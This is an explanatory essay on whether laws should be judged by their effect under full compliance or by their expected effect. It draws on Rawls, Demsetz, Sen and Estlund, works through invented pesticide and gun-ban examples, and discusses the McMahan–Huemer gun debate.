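# Judging policies by their expected effect or by their ideal effect

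## Two questions about a proposed law

People who argue over a proposed law may be asking either whether it would be good if everyone obeyed it or whether it would be good to enact it. These questions are easy to confuse, partly because they often have the same answer. A ban on drunk driving would do good if every driver obeyed it, and it still does good when some don't. But the answers can differ. A ban on a drug might end addiction if everyone obeyed it, but in practice it might hand the trade to gangs. The answers may also differ for bans on alcohol and weapons, and for recent proposals to ban or pause work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

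The first question is what would happen if the law existed and nobody broke it. Answering the second requires predicting who will obey the law, what the others will do instead, and what it will cost to catch them.

### Ideal effect and expected effect

A policy's ideal effect is the effect it would have under full compliance, meaning that everyone the rule applies to obeys it. Its expected effect is the average of its possible results, weighted by probability, given how people are likely to behave. Each effect is the difference between what would happen with the policy and what would happen without it. The present is the wrong baseline because the harm the policy is meant to reduce might grow or shrink on its own.

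An invented case shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose a pesticide poisons 1,000 farm workers a year and a legislature considers banning it. Inspection and policing would cost money that the legislature counts as equal in weight to 200 poisonings a year, whatever the farmers do. If every farmer obeyed, the ban would prevent all 1,000 poisonings, so its ideal effect is 1,000 − 200 = 800. The legislature's advisers, though, expect one of three things to happen:

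| After the ban | Probability | Poisonings prevented per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all farmers obey | 20% | 900 |
| About half obey | 50% | 400 |
| Smugglers bring in a stronger, unlabelled version | 30% | −300 |

The expected effect is 0.2 × 900 + 0.5 × 400 + 0.3 × (−300) − 200 = 90. The ban is still worth having, but its expected effect is only about a ninth of its ideal effect. If ten percentage points move from the first row to the third, the expected effect becomes 90 + 200 − 120 − 200 = −30, and the ban does harm on average. The ideal effect is still 800, because it assumes full compliance and so doesn't depend on how much smuggling there would be.

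(The expected effect isn't a prediction of what will happen. None of the three results comes to 90, and the likeliest of them comes to 200. It is a way of counting the bad chances along with the good ones before anyone knows which will come up.)

Government economists sometimes assume full compliance on purpose. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates the costs and benefits of a new rule against a baseline, which is the future without that rule. In its guidelines, EPA (2024) describes it as common practice to assume full compliance with existing rules in the baseline, even where some firms break them. A new rule therefore gets no credit for a clean-up that an old rule already required. The guidelines also allow a separate analysis that assumes less than full compliance. If the compliance rate is unknown and could substantially change the net benefits, analysts may need to compare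 the new rule against both baselines.

In July 2025, the EPA estimated the effects of giving oil and gas operators more time to meet emission rules (EPA 2025). At a 3% discount rate, operators would save $750 million in compliance costs over 2028–2039 and forgo $170 million worth of gas that they would otherwise have captured and sold. The agency assumed that operators would meet the deadlines, old or new, and cautioned readers about how to interpret that assumption. But an operator who would have ignored the old deadline saves no compliance costs when the agency moves it, and leaks the same gas either way. Both figures are therefore too high if many operators would have missed the old deadlines.

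### Why Rawls began with full compliance

The terms full and partial compliance come from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) looked for the principles that would regulate a "well-ordered" society, where everyone accepts the same principles of justice and the main institutions generally satisfy them. He presumed that everyone in such a society acts justly and does their part in upholding its institutions. He called this strict compliance, which is another term for full compliance. Partial compliance means that some people obey a rule and others do not. Rawls put the theory of punishment, just war, civil disobedience, revolution and compensation for injustice under that heading.

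For Rawls, ideal theory is the study of what a perfectly just society would be like, assuming that everyone complies with its rules and circumstances are favourable. Non-ideal theory is the study of what to do about injustice when people and conditions fall short. Rawls thought ideal theory had to come first.

Rawls granted that the problems of partial compliance are the "pressing and urgent matters" that people face in everyday life. He put them second because he believed that only an account of the ideal gives anyone a systematic grasp of them, though he acknowledged that he was partly assuming this. The ideal gives reformers an aim and lets them rank injustices by how far each departs from it, although Rawls admitted that this measure is very rough and leaves a good deal to intuition.

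Moen (2022), in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, argues that the assumption also helps determine what each person fairly owes. Suppose a thousand households need a flood wall that costs $100,000. If all of them pay, each owes $100. If 200 refuse, the others can still build the wall for $125 each, but on Moen's reading of Rawls, fairness cannot require them to pay the extra $25. Calculating the $100 share requires assuming that everyone pays. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, doubt that fairness limits people's duties in this way. Suppose ten children are drowning in a pond and nine of the ten adults beside it walk away. The tenth should surely save all ten children if she can do so without unreasonable sacrifice.

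A related defence starts from what members of a cooperative scheme may demand of one another. In a firm whose workers set their own rules, each worker is entitled to insist that the others follow them, whereas workers in a firm where management sets the rules answer only to management. In *Why Strict Compliance?*, May (2021) likens Rawls's just society to the first firm and argues that people have to work out rules of that kind assuming that everyone will follow them. The more usual reading instead treats the just society as a goal that people must identify before they can plan how to reach it.

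None of these is a reason to enact a particular statute on the ground that it would work well if everyone obeyed it. May says explicitly that arguments for a tax code, a speed limit or a workplace safety rule should not presume that everyone will comply. Rawls was concerned with the basic structure of a society, its constitution and main economic arrangements, and he reasoned quite differently about a single statute. He imagined rival religious sects collecting weapons for a civil war, and a government that bans firearms in response. The usual defences would make the ban impossible to enforce, so the government drops most of them, and weapons found in a house are enough to convict the owner unless he can show that someone else put them there. A perfectly just society would have no armed sects and no need for such a law. Rawls thought that citizens could still accept it, if the penalties weren't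 too severe, because the armed bands it might prevent would threaten their liberty more than the risk of wrongful conviction does. This is very close to judging the law by its expected effect on liberty.

### The debate since 2005

The argument over ideal theory intensified in the mid-2000s, more than thirty years after Rawls published his account. Charles Mills argued in 2005 that ideal theory works as an ideology because it draws attention away from the injustices that people actually suffer. In 2006, Amartya Sen called it irrelevant to practice, arguing that people can see that abolishing slavery makes a society more just without picturing a perfect one. He later compared this to judging a Dalí against a Picasso, which doesn't require knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world.

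Other critics challenged the compliance assumption itself. As Moen reports, Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit objected that it removes the hardest practical problem, designing incentives that people will respond to. David Schmidtz argued that choosing a principle means choosing a compliance problem, so nobody can leave compliance for later.

Moen thinks this misreads Rawls, who considered a set of principles seriously defective if real people could not bring themselves to follow it willingly. Kugelberg and Stemplowska agree that Rawls did not take full compliance as given; he asked under what conditions a society could sustain it. He also thought that even a just society needs penalties, largely to reassure people that others are doing their part. His example was an income tax, which he could hardly imagine working if it were voluntary.

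But Moen then makes a version of the charge that does seem justified. People find ways to game whatever rules officials derive from an ideal, and attempts to enforce fairness can leave everyone worse off or even make the society less fair. He concludes that the ideal can limit what institutions may demand of people but can't serve as a goal.

Critics and defenders of ideal theory have often argued about different claims. Critics mostly deny that ideal theory has to come first, while many defenders claim only that it has some value. Neither side needs to hold that legislators should pass a law because it would work well if everyone obeyed it.

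### Three sources of shortfall

A law can do less good than its ideal effect because people disobey it, because the enforcers fail, or because conditions are unfavourable. In the pesticide case, farmers may disobey by continuing to spray. The enforcers fail if inspectors take bribes, or if the legislature pays for so few inspectors that they reach only one farm in fifty. Conditions are unfavourable if there is no safer substitute, or if locusts arrive the year after the ban. The result is then worse than the legislature hoped, even if every farmer obeys and every inspector does his job.

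Rawls's assumption of strict compliance applies to both the farmers and the inspectors, because it supposes that everyone does his part. He assumed favourable circumstances separately. He divided non-ideal theory into two corresponding parts, one dealing with natural limits and historical accidents and the other with injustice.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that noncompliance varies in how many people break a rule, how much the rule matters, and why they break it. In a broad sense, it can even be innocent, as when a farmer who can't read the label on the drum breaks the ban unknowingly. On enforcers, Kugelberg and Stemplowska point to public choice theory, a branch of economics whose practitioners often assume that officials will be tempted to serve themselves, and look for incentives that will get the right results anyway.

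Distinguishing the sources of shortfall matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about another, or make it worse. Heavier fines may frighten the farmers into complying, but they have no effect on locusts and let inspectors demand larger bribes.

Citizens and legislators also face different decisions about disobedience. Someone who intends to obey must decide what to do when others won't, as a state under attack must decide how it may fight an aggressor that ignores the laws of war. A rule-maker, such as a legislature considering a ban, must decide which rule to issue when the people it applies to, perhaps all of them, are prone to fall short. Kugelberg and Stemplowska give the example of early pandemic lockdowns, when discussion was partly about what governments could expect of people inclined to carry on as before.

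### The disputed inference

The argument that runs the two questions together has two steps:

1. If everyone obeyed the law, the result would be better than if there were no such law.
2. Therefore, the legislature should enact the law.

The second step does not follow from the first. Step 1 describes one possible result of enacting the law, and enactment may have several. The pesticide ban satisfies step 1 under both sets of probabilities, by the same margin of 800, yet under the second set it does harm on average. The missing premise is this: *enacting the law would bring about full obedience, or something near enough to it that the result would still be better than having no such law.* That is a factual claim, and it has to cover both how many people will obey and how much of the benefit survives when the rest don't. (The argument also takes for granted that no better law is available and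 that a good result is enough to justify a ban. Someone could grant the factual premise and still object to either.)

A law may be the right one to pass even if its ideal effect is worse than its expected effect. Suppose a town wants traffic to move at 30 miles an hour and knows that its drivers go about five over the posted limit. It might sensibly post a limit of 25. If everyone obeyed that limit, traffic would be slower than the town wants, but the town expects drivers to go about 30.

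The first question is still useful. Kugelberg and Stemplowska argue that everyone needs to ask it in at least a narrow sense. Whoever proposes a rule, they say, should know what would happen if everyone followed it, because people might. The answer also helps measure the harm done by disobedience. Under the first set of probabilities in the pesticide case, the ideal effect is 800 and the expected effect is 90, so perfect obedience would mean 710 fewer poisonings a year than the obedience the legislature expects. That is the most the legislature could gain by raising compliance.

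Philosophers disagree about how much the missing premise matters. On one view, which Michael Huemer has made into a test for laws, it is essential, because a law is only as good as the effects of enacting it. David Estlund has argued that an ideal can still be correct even if people will disobey it, so foreseeable evasion may be a reason against a law without being a reason to give up the standard behind it. Rule consequentialists judge a rule by how well it works when most people accept it. This assumes less than universal obedience, but more than many real laws can expect. Some people hold that a ban can be right or wrong whatever its effect, for instance because of the rights it protects or overrides.

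## The view that a law is judged by what enacting it will do

On this view, the good that a law would do if everyone obeyed it is no reason to enact it. The ideal effect is at most evidence of the expected effect, so a legislature with a decent estimate of the expected effect can ignore the ideal effect. The view's strongest defence came from a dispute among philosophers about whether the United States should ban private guns.

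In the *New York Times* in December 2012, the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan concluded that the United States should ban private gun ownership "entirely, or almost entirely" (quoted in Chopra 2012, *Liberal Democracies and Armed Insurrections*). Defenders of gun rights compare such a ban to snatching a woman's gun away just as a killer approaches her. McMahan answered that her fundamental right is to security from attack. A ban respects this right, he argued, if it leaves her much less vulnerable overall, so his answer depends on a prediction about what the ban would do.

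### Disarming a prison and disarming a country

In *A Challenge to Gun Rights* (April 2015), McMahan disputed two claims that he thought most of the case for gun rights rests on. One is that people are safer when more of them have guns, because attackers fear armed victims. The other is that the right of self-defence includes a right not to be deprived of the most effective means of it. If these claims are true, he reasoned, they should hold most strongly for prisoners, who are in constant danger of attack, are forbidden to own weapons, and have guards who can't always be there to protect them.

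Yet hardly anyone thinks that prisoners would be safer with guns. McMahan took it as obvious that armed prisoners without guards would be in more danger than unarmed prisoners with guards. Nor did he think that prisoners' convictions explain why the state may disarm them, since even a convicted criminal keeps the right to defend himself against a wrongful attack. His explanation was that disarming everyone under guard gives each prisoner a higher expected level of security than arming everyone would. He said that the same holds outside prisons. In a footnote he compared the US murder rate in 2011, 4.7 per 100,000 people, with a rate of 3 per 100,000 in local jails between 2000 and 2010. (That comparison says little about guns, because jails differ from cities in so many other ways.)

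Buchanan and Stell, in *McMahan's Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment*, replied that McMahan had moved from the claim that a fully effective gun ban would be good to the claim that attempting one would be good. They said this ignored the problem of the second best, which is roughly that a step towards the best outcome can make things worse when the rest of that outcome is out of reach. They predicted that an attempted ban would create a black market, enrich organised crime, corrupt the police and leave law-abiding people less safe than lawbreakers. They pointed out that banning alcohol in prisons, which have walls, searches and guards, had nothing like the consequences of banning it across the United States.

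Buchanan and Stell also noticed that the prison example assumes good protection as well as good enforcement. At most, they said, McMahan had shown that people would be safer under a fully effective ban combined with fully effective policing. American law gives prison authorities a duty to protect inmates, but courts have denied that the police owe any such duty to individual citizens. One reader objected that prisons don't protect inmates well either, since rape and assault are common there. The reply was that the point holds even if prisons are unsafe, because they are controlled closely enough to prevent some of the side effects that a national ban would probably have, such as a large black market.

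This is a good reply to an argument for a ban, but McMahan did not make one in his post. He was arguing against the principle that the state violates a person's rights whenever it leaves her without a gun that would have saved her. Prisoners are a counterexample to that principle whether or not a national ban would work. In the comments below their reply, Buchanan and Stell agreed that McMahan had not explicitly argued for a ban, and said they had wanted to make clear that his argument doesn't support one.

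McMahan had also raised the enforcement problem himself. Defenders of gun rights cite statistics suggesting that violent crime rises after a city bans handguns. He answered that these figures show, at most, what happens when cooperative people surrender their guns and determined criminals keep theirs. This is a fair defence of the idea that a society without guns would be safer, since no city in the statistics became such a society. It does much less to support another city ban, which would presumably disarm the same cooperative people. One reader asked why, if bans don't disarm criminals, guns should be taken from people who commit no crimes. A national ban might do better than a city's because nobody could get round it by driving to the next county, but that is a prediction about enforcement, which the prison example can't support.

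### Who would give up their guns

The following year, in *Gun Rights and Noncompliance*, Huemer (2016) turned the complaint about enforcement into a test for any law. He wrote that the question is whether things will be better when the people most likely to follow the law do so and "those who can be expected to break it break it", never whether it would be good if everyone followed it. He thought most people already reason this way about drug laws.

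Huemer put the number of guns in the United States at about 270 million, against 247 million adults. Guns last so long that a hundred-year-old one may still work, so even if production stopped at once he didn't expect the supply to run out this century. Some owners would comply with a ban and others wouldn't, and his argument turns on which ones. It can be set out like this:

1. People who own guns for crime respect the law less, on average, than people who own them for protection, hunting or sport.
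2. So if the government bans guns, peaceful owners are more likely to give theirs up than criminals are.
3. Peaceful owners are very unlikely to murder anyone, so disarming them prevents few murders.
4. Their guns also protect people, partly because criminals are afraid of meeting an armed victim.
5. So a ban would remove a lot of protection and not much danger.

This kind of partial compliance, in which the least dangerous people obey and the most dangerous evade, is called selective compliance. The worry is much older than the modern gun debate. A reader of McMahan's post quoted a passage from Thomas Paine's collected writings, according to which a world without arms would be as balanced as one in which everyone has them, "but since some will not, others dare not lay them aside".

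Premise 1 is plausible. Someone prepared to commit armed robbery is unlikely to be deterred by a lesser charge for owning the gun. Premise 2 is less certain, because criminals may respond to prices even if they don't respect laws. Huemer himself says that a drug ban forces users to buy from criminals at high prices, and a gun ban might likewise make guns too expensive for some robbers. He also predicts that many ordinary Americans would refuse to hand over their guns. The more people refuse, the less selective compliance is and the less protection the ban removes.

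The most familiar objection to premise 3 is that ordinary people sometimes snap and shoot a relative or neighbour during a quarrel. Supporters of gun control point out that murderers usually know their victims. Huemer answers that the people a victim knows may include his drug dealer or fellow gang members, and that people with criminal records commit most homicides. He asks readers how often they have seen an adult with no criminal record even punch a friend or relative over a disagreement. His reasoning is sound, since a killer who knows the victim need not be an ordinary citizen. His evidence is weaker, because he relies on a news website and an About.com page for the criminal records of those involved in murders and the share of murders linked to gangs and drugs. For premise 4, he cites an academic source, a 1986 book by James Wright and Peter Rossi reporting surveys in which criminals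 said they feared armed victims more than the police.

His argument also covers only violent crime, and McMahan's figure of around thirty gun deaths a day in the United States likewise leaves out suicides. Disarming people who pose no danger to others could still save lives if some of them, or members of their families, would otherwise use the gun in the house to kill themselves. Criminals also get guns that peaceful owners have sold or had stolen, so a ban that only peaceful owners obeyed might slowly reduce the number of guns that criminals can get.

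It helps to see how much each premise contributes. Suppose a town has 10,000 gun owners, most of them peaceful, who between them shoot and kill 100 people a year. All the figures here are invented:

| Owners | Number | Killings per year before a ban | Share who obey the ban | Killings prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peaceful | 9,000 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Criminal | 1,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
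| All | 10,000 | 100 | 73% | 17 |

Nearly three quarters of owners obey, yet the ban prevents only about a sixth of the killings. Selective compliance removes most of the benefit, but the ban still saves 17 lives, so premises 1 to 3 can't show that it does harm. Huemer needs premise 4 or some other harm to show that. Suppose that peaceful owners' guns had been preventing 25 other killings a year. If 80% of those owners disarm, 20 of those killings now happen, and the ban causes three more deaths than it prevents. If the guns had been preventing only 10 killings, eight now happen, and the ban still saves nine lives on balance. Huemer's statement that restrictive gun laws tend to have "approximately the opposite of their intended effect" therefore depends heavily on how much protection guns provide, and criminologists disagree sharply about that.

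Some cases need no such estimate. Kuznicki, then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives radical pacifism as an example. He expects that a world of only pacifists would be peaceful, but that one with 99% pacifists and 1% fascists would be hell. In that case, 99% compliance is worse than a much lower rate, because each additional pacifist leaves the fascists with less resistance. A gun ban would be similar only if the people who gave up their guns had been deterring those who kept theirs.

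Huemer's test can also support a ban that many people evade. *Treating Guns Like Alcohol* (The Dish, 2012) excerpts a column in which Ross Douthat predicted that a sweeping American gun ban would face some of the same problems as Prohibition, with enough guns already in circulation to supply a black market more or less indefinitely. He still thought the ban would probably save lives, as he thought Prohibition probably had. Someone who accepts the test can therefore expect the black market Douthat predicted and still disagree with Huemer about the ban.

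Huemer later became more cautious about the evidence. *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* gives the compliance argument one sentence, as something that "some argue", at the end of a list of disputed findings. Huemer writes that an unbiased review would find the evidence inconclusive on most of the questions researchers have studied. He still opposes a ban because he thinks it would violate rights, so its benefits would have to be many times greater than its harms to justify it. In *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, Crummett and Swenson reject that argument from rights, but they also leave the factual question open. They say their defence of gun control is compatible with gun control causing more deaths than it prevents. If the evidence is as unclear as Huemer says, his test identifies the right question but doesn't answer it, and his presumption against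 a ban comes from his claim about rights.

### Comparing one real option with another

The economist Harold Demsetz had made the general point in 1969, in a critique of a paper by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention, and had concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other body not run for profit, to finance research. Demsetz objected that nobody could establish this by examining free enterprise alone. *The Nirvana Approach* (Fraser Institute, 2023) compares Arrow to a skating judge who awards the prize to the second contestant after watching only the first.

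Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal and concluding from any gap between them that the existing arrangement is inefficient. He recommended comparing real arrangements with one another instead. Analysts may still use the ideal to measure how far each practical option falls short and choose the one that seems likely to fall least short, according to the passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021).

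Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three mistakes, and supporters of a ban can make all of them. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to assume that the government will solve a problem because the market hasn't. Someone who lists the harms guns do and assumes a ban would remove them makes a similar mistake. The "free lunch" fallacy is to forget that the remedy has costs, which for a ban include police, courts and prisons. The "people could be different" fallacy is to judge an arrangement by how it would work if people lacked a trait they have.

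Demsetz's main example of the last mistake was insurance. People take less care once they are insured, so insurers refuse to cover some risks. Arrow counted this as a failure of the market, while Demsetz treated the carelessness as a cost of providing insurance. He pointed out that mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it would cost too much to dig out, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. People's willingness to break a ban is also a cost, and a legislature that leaves it out underestimates the cost of the law, just as it would if it left out the inspectors' wages.

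According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz granted that ideal government intervention might improve matters but complained that Arrow hadn't shown that actual intervention would. He was much more confident about removing monopolies that the law had created. In a passage quoted in Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), he gives two reasons: a government can eliminate such a monopoly, and the competition that replaces it works in fairly predictable ways. A proposed ban can be judged on the same two points. In the American gun case, it is doubtful that the government could eliminate the guns or that anyone can predict what people would do instead.

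Amartya Sen also wants to compare available options, but for a different reason. As the Picasso and Dalí example suggests, he thinks nobody needs a picture of perfect justice to rank two imperfect societies. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice* (2008), Sen compared the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people lacked medical insurance, with a United States that had fixed this and kept all its other problems. Neither society is perfectly just, but the one with universal insurance is surely more just. Kamm reports in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen also thinks people can settle some questions about which of two arrangements is more just without being able to settle them all.

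Sen's argument doesn't replace Demsetz's, though. The insurance example compares two states of society, but a legislature can only vote for a law, and the result depends on how people respond to it. Someone could judge that the United States would be better without private guns than it is today, without thinking about perfection at all, and then conclude that Congress should ban guns. This inference satisfies everything Sen asks for, but it is faulty in the same way as before. To avoid the mistake, one has to compare *enacting the ban*, including the evasion that would follow, with *not enacting it*.

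Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post responding to Sen's later book, disputes his claim that comparisons don't need ideals. It argues that some practical choices do require an ideal, such as whether one generation should make sacrifices so that later ones can live in a more just society. A gun ban could raise this question. If old guns stay in circulation for decades, the people alive when the ban begins would live with most of the smuggling, and their grandchildren would get most of the benefit. A forecast can include both effects, but it can't determine how to weigh the grandchildren's safety against their grandparents'.

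### What would happen without the ban

Opponents of a ban can idealise too. It is easy to predict in detail how people would evade a law and then compare the result with a peaceful society that wouldn't exist without the law either. Demsetz's approach therefore requires symmetry: *compare a realistic ban with a realistic absence of a ban.*

In *Why Gun 'Control' Is Not Enough* (2012), excerpted on the blog Turtle Talk, McMahan argues that when most citizens are armed, criminals get better weapons and become quicker to use them. People with guns may be safer than they would be without them, but people without guns become steadily more vulnerable. This differs from the idealised picture of a country without a gun ban, where careful citizens carry guns and attackers leave them alone. If McMahan is right, the lack of a ban also has selective effects, which fall on people who don't want a gun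 or can't use one.

The same prediction about what a ban would do can support opposite verdicts, depending on the baseline. In the invented town, the ban prevented 17 killings but also prevented 20 rescues, so the yearly total of killings rose from 100 to 103. Suppose that without the ban attackers would have armed themselves more heavily and the total would have risen to 110. By preventing this, the ban saves seven lives a year, although there are more killings than before it began. An opponent who instead imagines that armed citizens would have deterred enough attackers to bring the total down to 90 will say that the ban causes 13 more deaths a year.

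The alternative to a ban is also usually some other kind of law, so a ban that performs badly can still be better than the alternatives available. Kyle Swan, on the blog *Dance of Reason*, argues that bans usually redirect a market instead of ending it, and that other kinds of regulation tend to work better. But people evade milder rules too, and Swan doubts that waiting periods, registration or buy-back programmes would achieve much in the United States. He would prefer the government to buy fewer weapons, since he thinks its spending drives the supply, though he admits that he doesn't really know what would work.

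One of Swan's readers doubted that all bans work alike, because marijuana is easy to grow and hide but a private citizen would have trouble concealing a tank. Another asked whether a gun ban would be *worse* than no ban or merely no better, and suggested that it might do some good by signaling that society won't tolerate gun violence. Swan replied that the evidence shows that bans tend to make things worse. He added that buyers and sellers of illegal goods seldom complain to the police, so officers can choose whom to search, and that in the drug war their choices have perpetuated racial injustice. The public signal and the unfair searches would both be effects of enacting the ban, so an estimate of its expected effect should include both.

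The comparison should also make the same assumptions about people on both sides. Demsetz observed that government employees are as likely to be averse to risk as anyone in business, so an economist who counts risk aversion against private firms has to count it against officials too. Similarly, someone who expects gun owners to defy a ban and police officers to take bribes under it can't assume that, without the ban, the owners would lock up every gun and the police would arrive on time.

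Critics of idealised governments sometimes idealise the market. Arrow complained that the economy lacked certain contracts for passing risk to other people. Demsetz asked readers to suppose that these contracts were missing because they cost more to provide than they were worth. The Fraser Institute turns this supposition into a conclusion and calls the missing contracts a market success, arguing that markets weed out whatever costs more than it is worth. That argument assumes markets work well, which was the point in dispute. Demsetz himself may not have followed his own rule. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, says that Demsetz claimed to compare institutions in his well-known 1967 paper on property rights but analysed only one, and calls the paper a perfect example of the nirvana approach that Demsetz condemned two years later.

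## The view that foreseeable disobedience does not refute an ideal

Someone can agree that a legislature should judge a law by its expected effect and still think that everyone ought to live up to the standard behind it. If nobody ought to shoot a shopkeeper to steal money, that remains true when a legislature rejects a gun ban because robbers would ignore it. The American philosopher David Estlund has defended this position at length.

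Estlund calls the fear of setting moral standards too high "utopophobia". His early article, *Utopophobia*, opens with Machiavelli's warning that whoever neglects what people do for what they ought to do will ruin himself. Estlund grants that there is wisdom in this but worries about its chilling effect on philosophy. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of his later book, Estlund (2020) argues that a theory of justice isn't defective merely because no society is ever likely to meet its standard, and that it could still be true. He adds that he is defending principles of justice, not practical proposals, which people should make in light of what they know about human behaviour.

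### Cannot and will not

Estlund's target is an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. People are not required to do what they cannot do.
2. People will never meet this standard of justice.
3. So they are not required to meet it.

Estlund accepts the first step for the sake of argument. But the conclusion needs the premise that people *cannot* meet the standard, and the second step is only that they *will not*. He points out that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he is never going to. David Enoch, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a critic of Estlund's larger project, agrees with him here. In *Against Utopianism* (2018), Enoch imagines telling someone to save a drowning child, where "I can't" may be a good answer but "I'm not going to" is barely an answer.

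Some people can't bring themselves to do what they should, which looks more like a real inability. Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia, compulsion or illness. He either won't really try or will give up when he might have succeeded, and it would be silly of him to claim that this exempts him. Nina is next in the queue, just as selfish and asking for the same exemption, and Kim is behind her. The queue might contain every human being, but that wouldn't strengthen anyone's case. Estlund concludes that even if selfishness is part of human nature, this doesn't refute a theory that requires people to be less selfish. In a line that Moen quotes, he calls people's failure to meet a standard they could meet "a defect of people, not of the theory".

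The queue example is convincing partly because Bill's motive is bad. Plato required parents to hand over their children for strangers to raise, and critics object that parents could never bring themselves to do it. A queue of such parents is quite different from a queue of Bills, because their attachment to their children isn't obviously a fault. Enoch suspects that Estlund's argument works only up to a point, and that what people ought to do may have to be compatible with their nature, but his own argument doesn't depend on this. He also notes an exception for duties that depend on other people doing theirs. If one of two neighbours announces that he won't pay his half of a shared fence, the other may refuse too, and then perhaps neither has a duty to pay.

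These doubts make little difference to most of the laws discussed so far. A farmer can stop spraying a pesticide, and a collector can hand in a gun. A drug ban is a harder case, because Estlund's example leaves out compulsion and illness, and some addicts may suffer from both.

### Professor Procrastinate

In a well-known example that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986, a journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. The question is whether that future failure changes whether he ought to accept.

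Suppose his review would be worth 10, a review by the next person on the journal's list would be worth 6, and having no review would be worth 0. Accepting and writing the review is best, declining is second best, and accepting without writing it is worst.

*Actualists* ask what would actually happen if he took each option. They conclude that he ought to decline, because accepting would lead to no review and declining would lead to a decent one. *Possibilists* look at the best course open to him, which begins with accepting. They conclude that he ought to accept and that his laziness is no reason to decline. Both answers are awkward, because the possibilist tells him to do something that will leave the journal with nothing, and the actualist releases him from a task because of his own bad habits.

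Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they also thought that the professor ought to *accept and write*. They denied only that this gives him a duty to accept, even though he cannot accept and write without accepting. Doing part of the best plan can be worse than doing none of it, and here accepting without writing is 6 worse than declining. An editor who is unsure whether the professor will finish can use the same numbers. If the chance that he finishes is *p*, inviting him is worth 10*p* on average, which beats the other reviewer's 6 only if *p* is above 0.6.

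Estlund uses the case to separate two kinds of requirement. An *aspirational* requirement ("non-concessive" in the *Precis*) is to do what is best, which for the professor is to accept the review and write it. A *concessive* requirement is what someone ought to do given that they won't do what is best, which for him is arguably to decline. The two don't contradict each other, because the second applies only if he won't write the review.

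The requirement to decline applies only because he is going to violate the requirement to accept and write the review. That second requirement applies whatever he does. If he declines, he makes the best of his own failing, but he has still failed to do something he should have done.

Enoch compares this to a distinction utilitarians draw. They say the right act is the one that produces the most good, but they don't advise people to calculate this before every act, because calculating takes time and people do it badly. In the same way, a hopelessly high standard can be true even if it is a poor guide to setting goals.

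The professor's problem has a social version, which Estlund calls Build and Comply. Suppose justice requires a society to build certain institutions and comply with them, but the society won't comply even if it builds them. It doesn't follow that the society ought to build them, and he thinks it arguably ought not to.

If "build" means "enact a law", this is the inference that Huemer attacked. A philosopher who defends ideals that nobody will ever meet can therefore accept Huemer's criticism. He would add that a society which sensibly decides not to enact the law, because its members would break it, may still be violating a requirement of justice.

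Estlund's ideal also covers far more than obedience to a single law. He uses "prime justice" to mean the institutions that a society should have when every person and group in it does nothing wrong. A gun ban's ideal effect is the effect it would have if people obeyed it, although some of them might still want to kill. Under prime justice nobody would murder anyone, so preventing murder would be no reason for a ban. A law can therefore have an excellent ideal effect without belonging to the ideal society. Enoch similarly points out that "compliance" can mean obeying one speed limit, all the traffic laws or everything that justice requires.

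### The ideal as a benchmark and as a gauge

An ideal might still help a legislature even if it doesn't determine what to enact. It might serve as a long-term target for reform, a benchmark for ranking the real options, or a standard for judging what people may justifiably do in response to injustice.

Rawls's idea is to use the ideal as a benchmark and rank injustices by how far they depart from it, so that one option is better than another if it is closer to the ideal. This ranking depends on the respect in which an option is closer. A town where nobody ever stole would have no locks, no night watchmen and no fund to compensate victims. If a real town threw away its locks, it would be closer to the ideal town in having no locks but further from it in having more burglaries.

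This is the problem of the second best again. Enoch gives the example of someone who ought to cross a street but can't get all the way over. It doesn't follow that she should get as close as she can to the other side. Enoch reports that Estlund, the best-known defender of unreachable ideals, calls this kind of mistake "the approximation fallacy" in unpublished work, so Estlund also rejects the simple version of the benchmark.

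A defender of the benchmark can choose a better measure of distance from the ideal and count burglaries instead of locks, but then the ideal isn't needed to compare towns. A town with 40 burglaries a year is doing better in this respect than one with 60, and we can see that without picturing the ideal town, which has none.

According to a note in Enoch's paper, Wayne Sumner suggested that justice may be like roundness, in that people can't compare degrees of it without an ideal. Judging which of two objects is more spherical does seem to require the idea of a perfect sphere. But an object can depart from a sphere by bulging or by being dented, whereas with most of the harms that a ban is meant to reduce, such as poisonings, fewer is always better. Punishment may be an exception, since a sentence can be unjustly harsh or light. Even then, a judge needs to know the right sentence for the offence,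 and the idea of a perfect society doesn't include one, because such a society has no offences.

The benchmark still has a modest use, which is to expose errors in how someone ranks societies. A method that ranks the perfect society anywhere but first must be flawed. Thinking about a nightmare society can also expose errors, because it should rank last.

Defenders of ideal theory sometimes compare it to the physics of frictionless surfaces, which don't exist but help students understand real ones. Enoch thinks the comparison holds only where removing disobedience leaves roughly the same problem to solve. A society of perfectly obedient people would still have to decide how to share out its resources. But it would have no wars, so its theory of just war would simply be pacifism. The comparison works for some bans and not for others. Honest and careful farmers might go on using a pesticide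 that poisons people, so it is useful to know what would happen if they all stopped. But much of the case for a gun ban depends on the fact that some people will use guns to do wrong.

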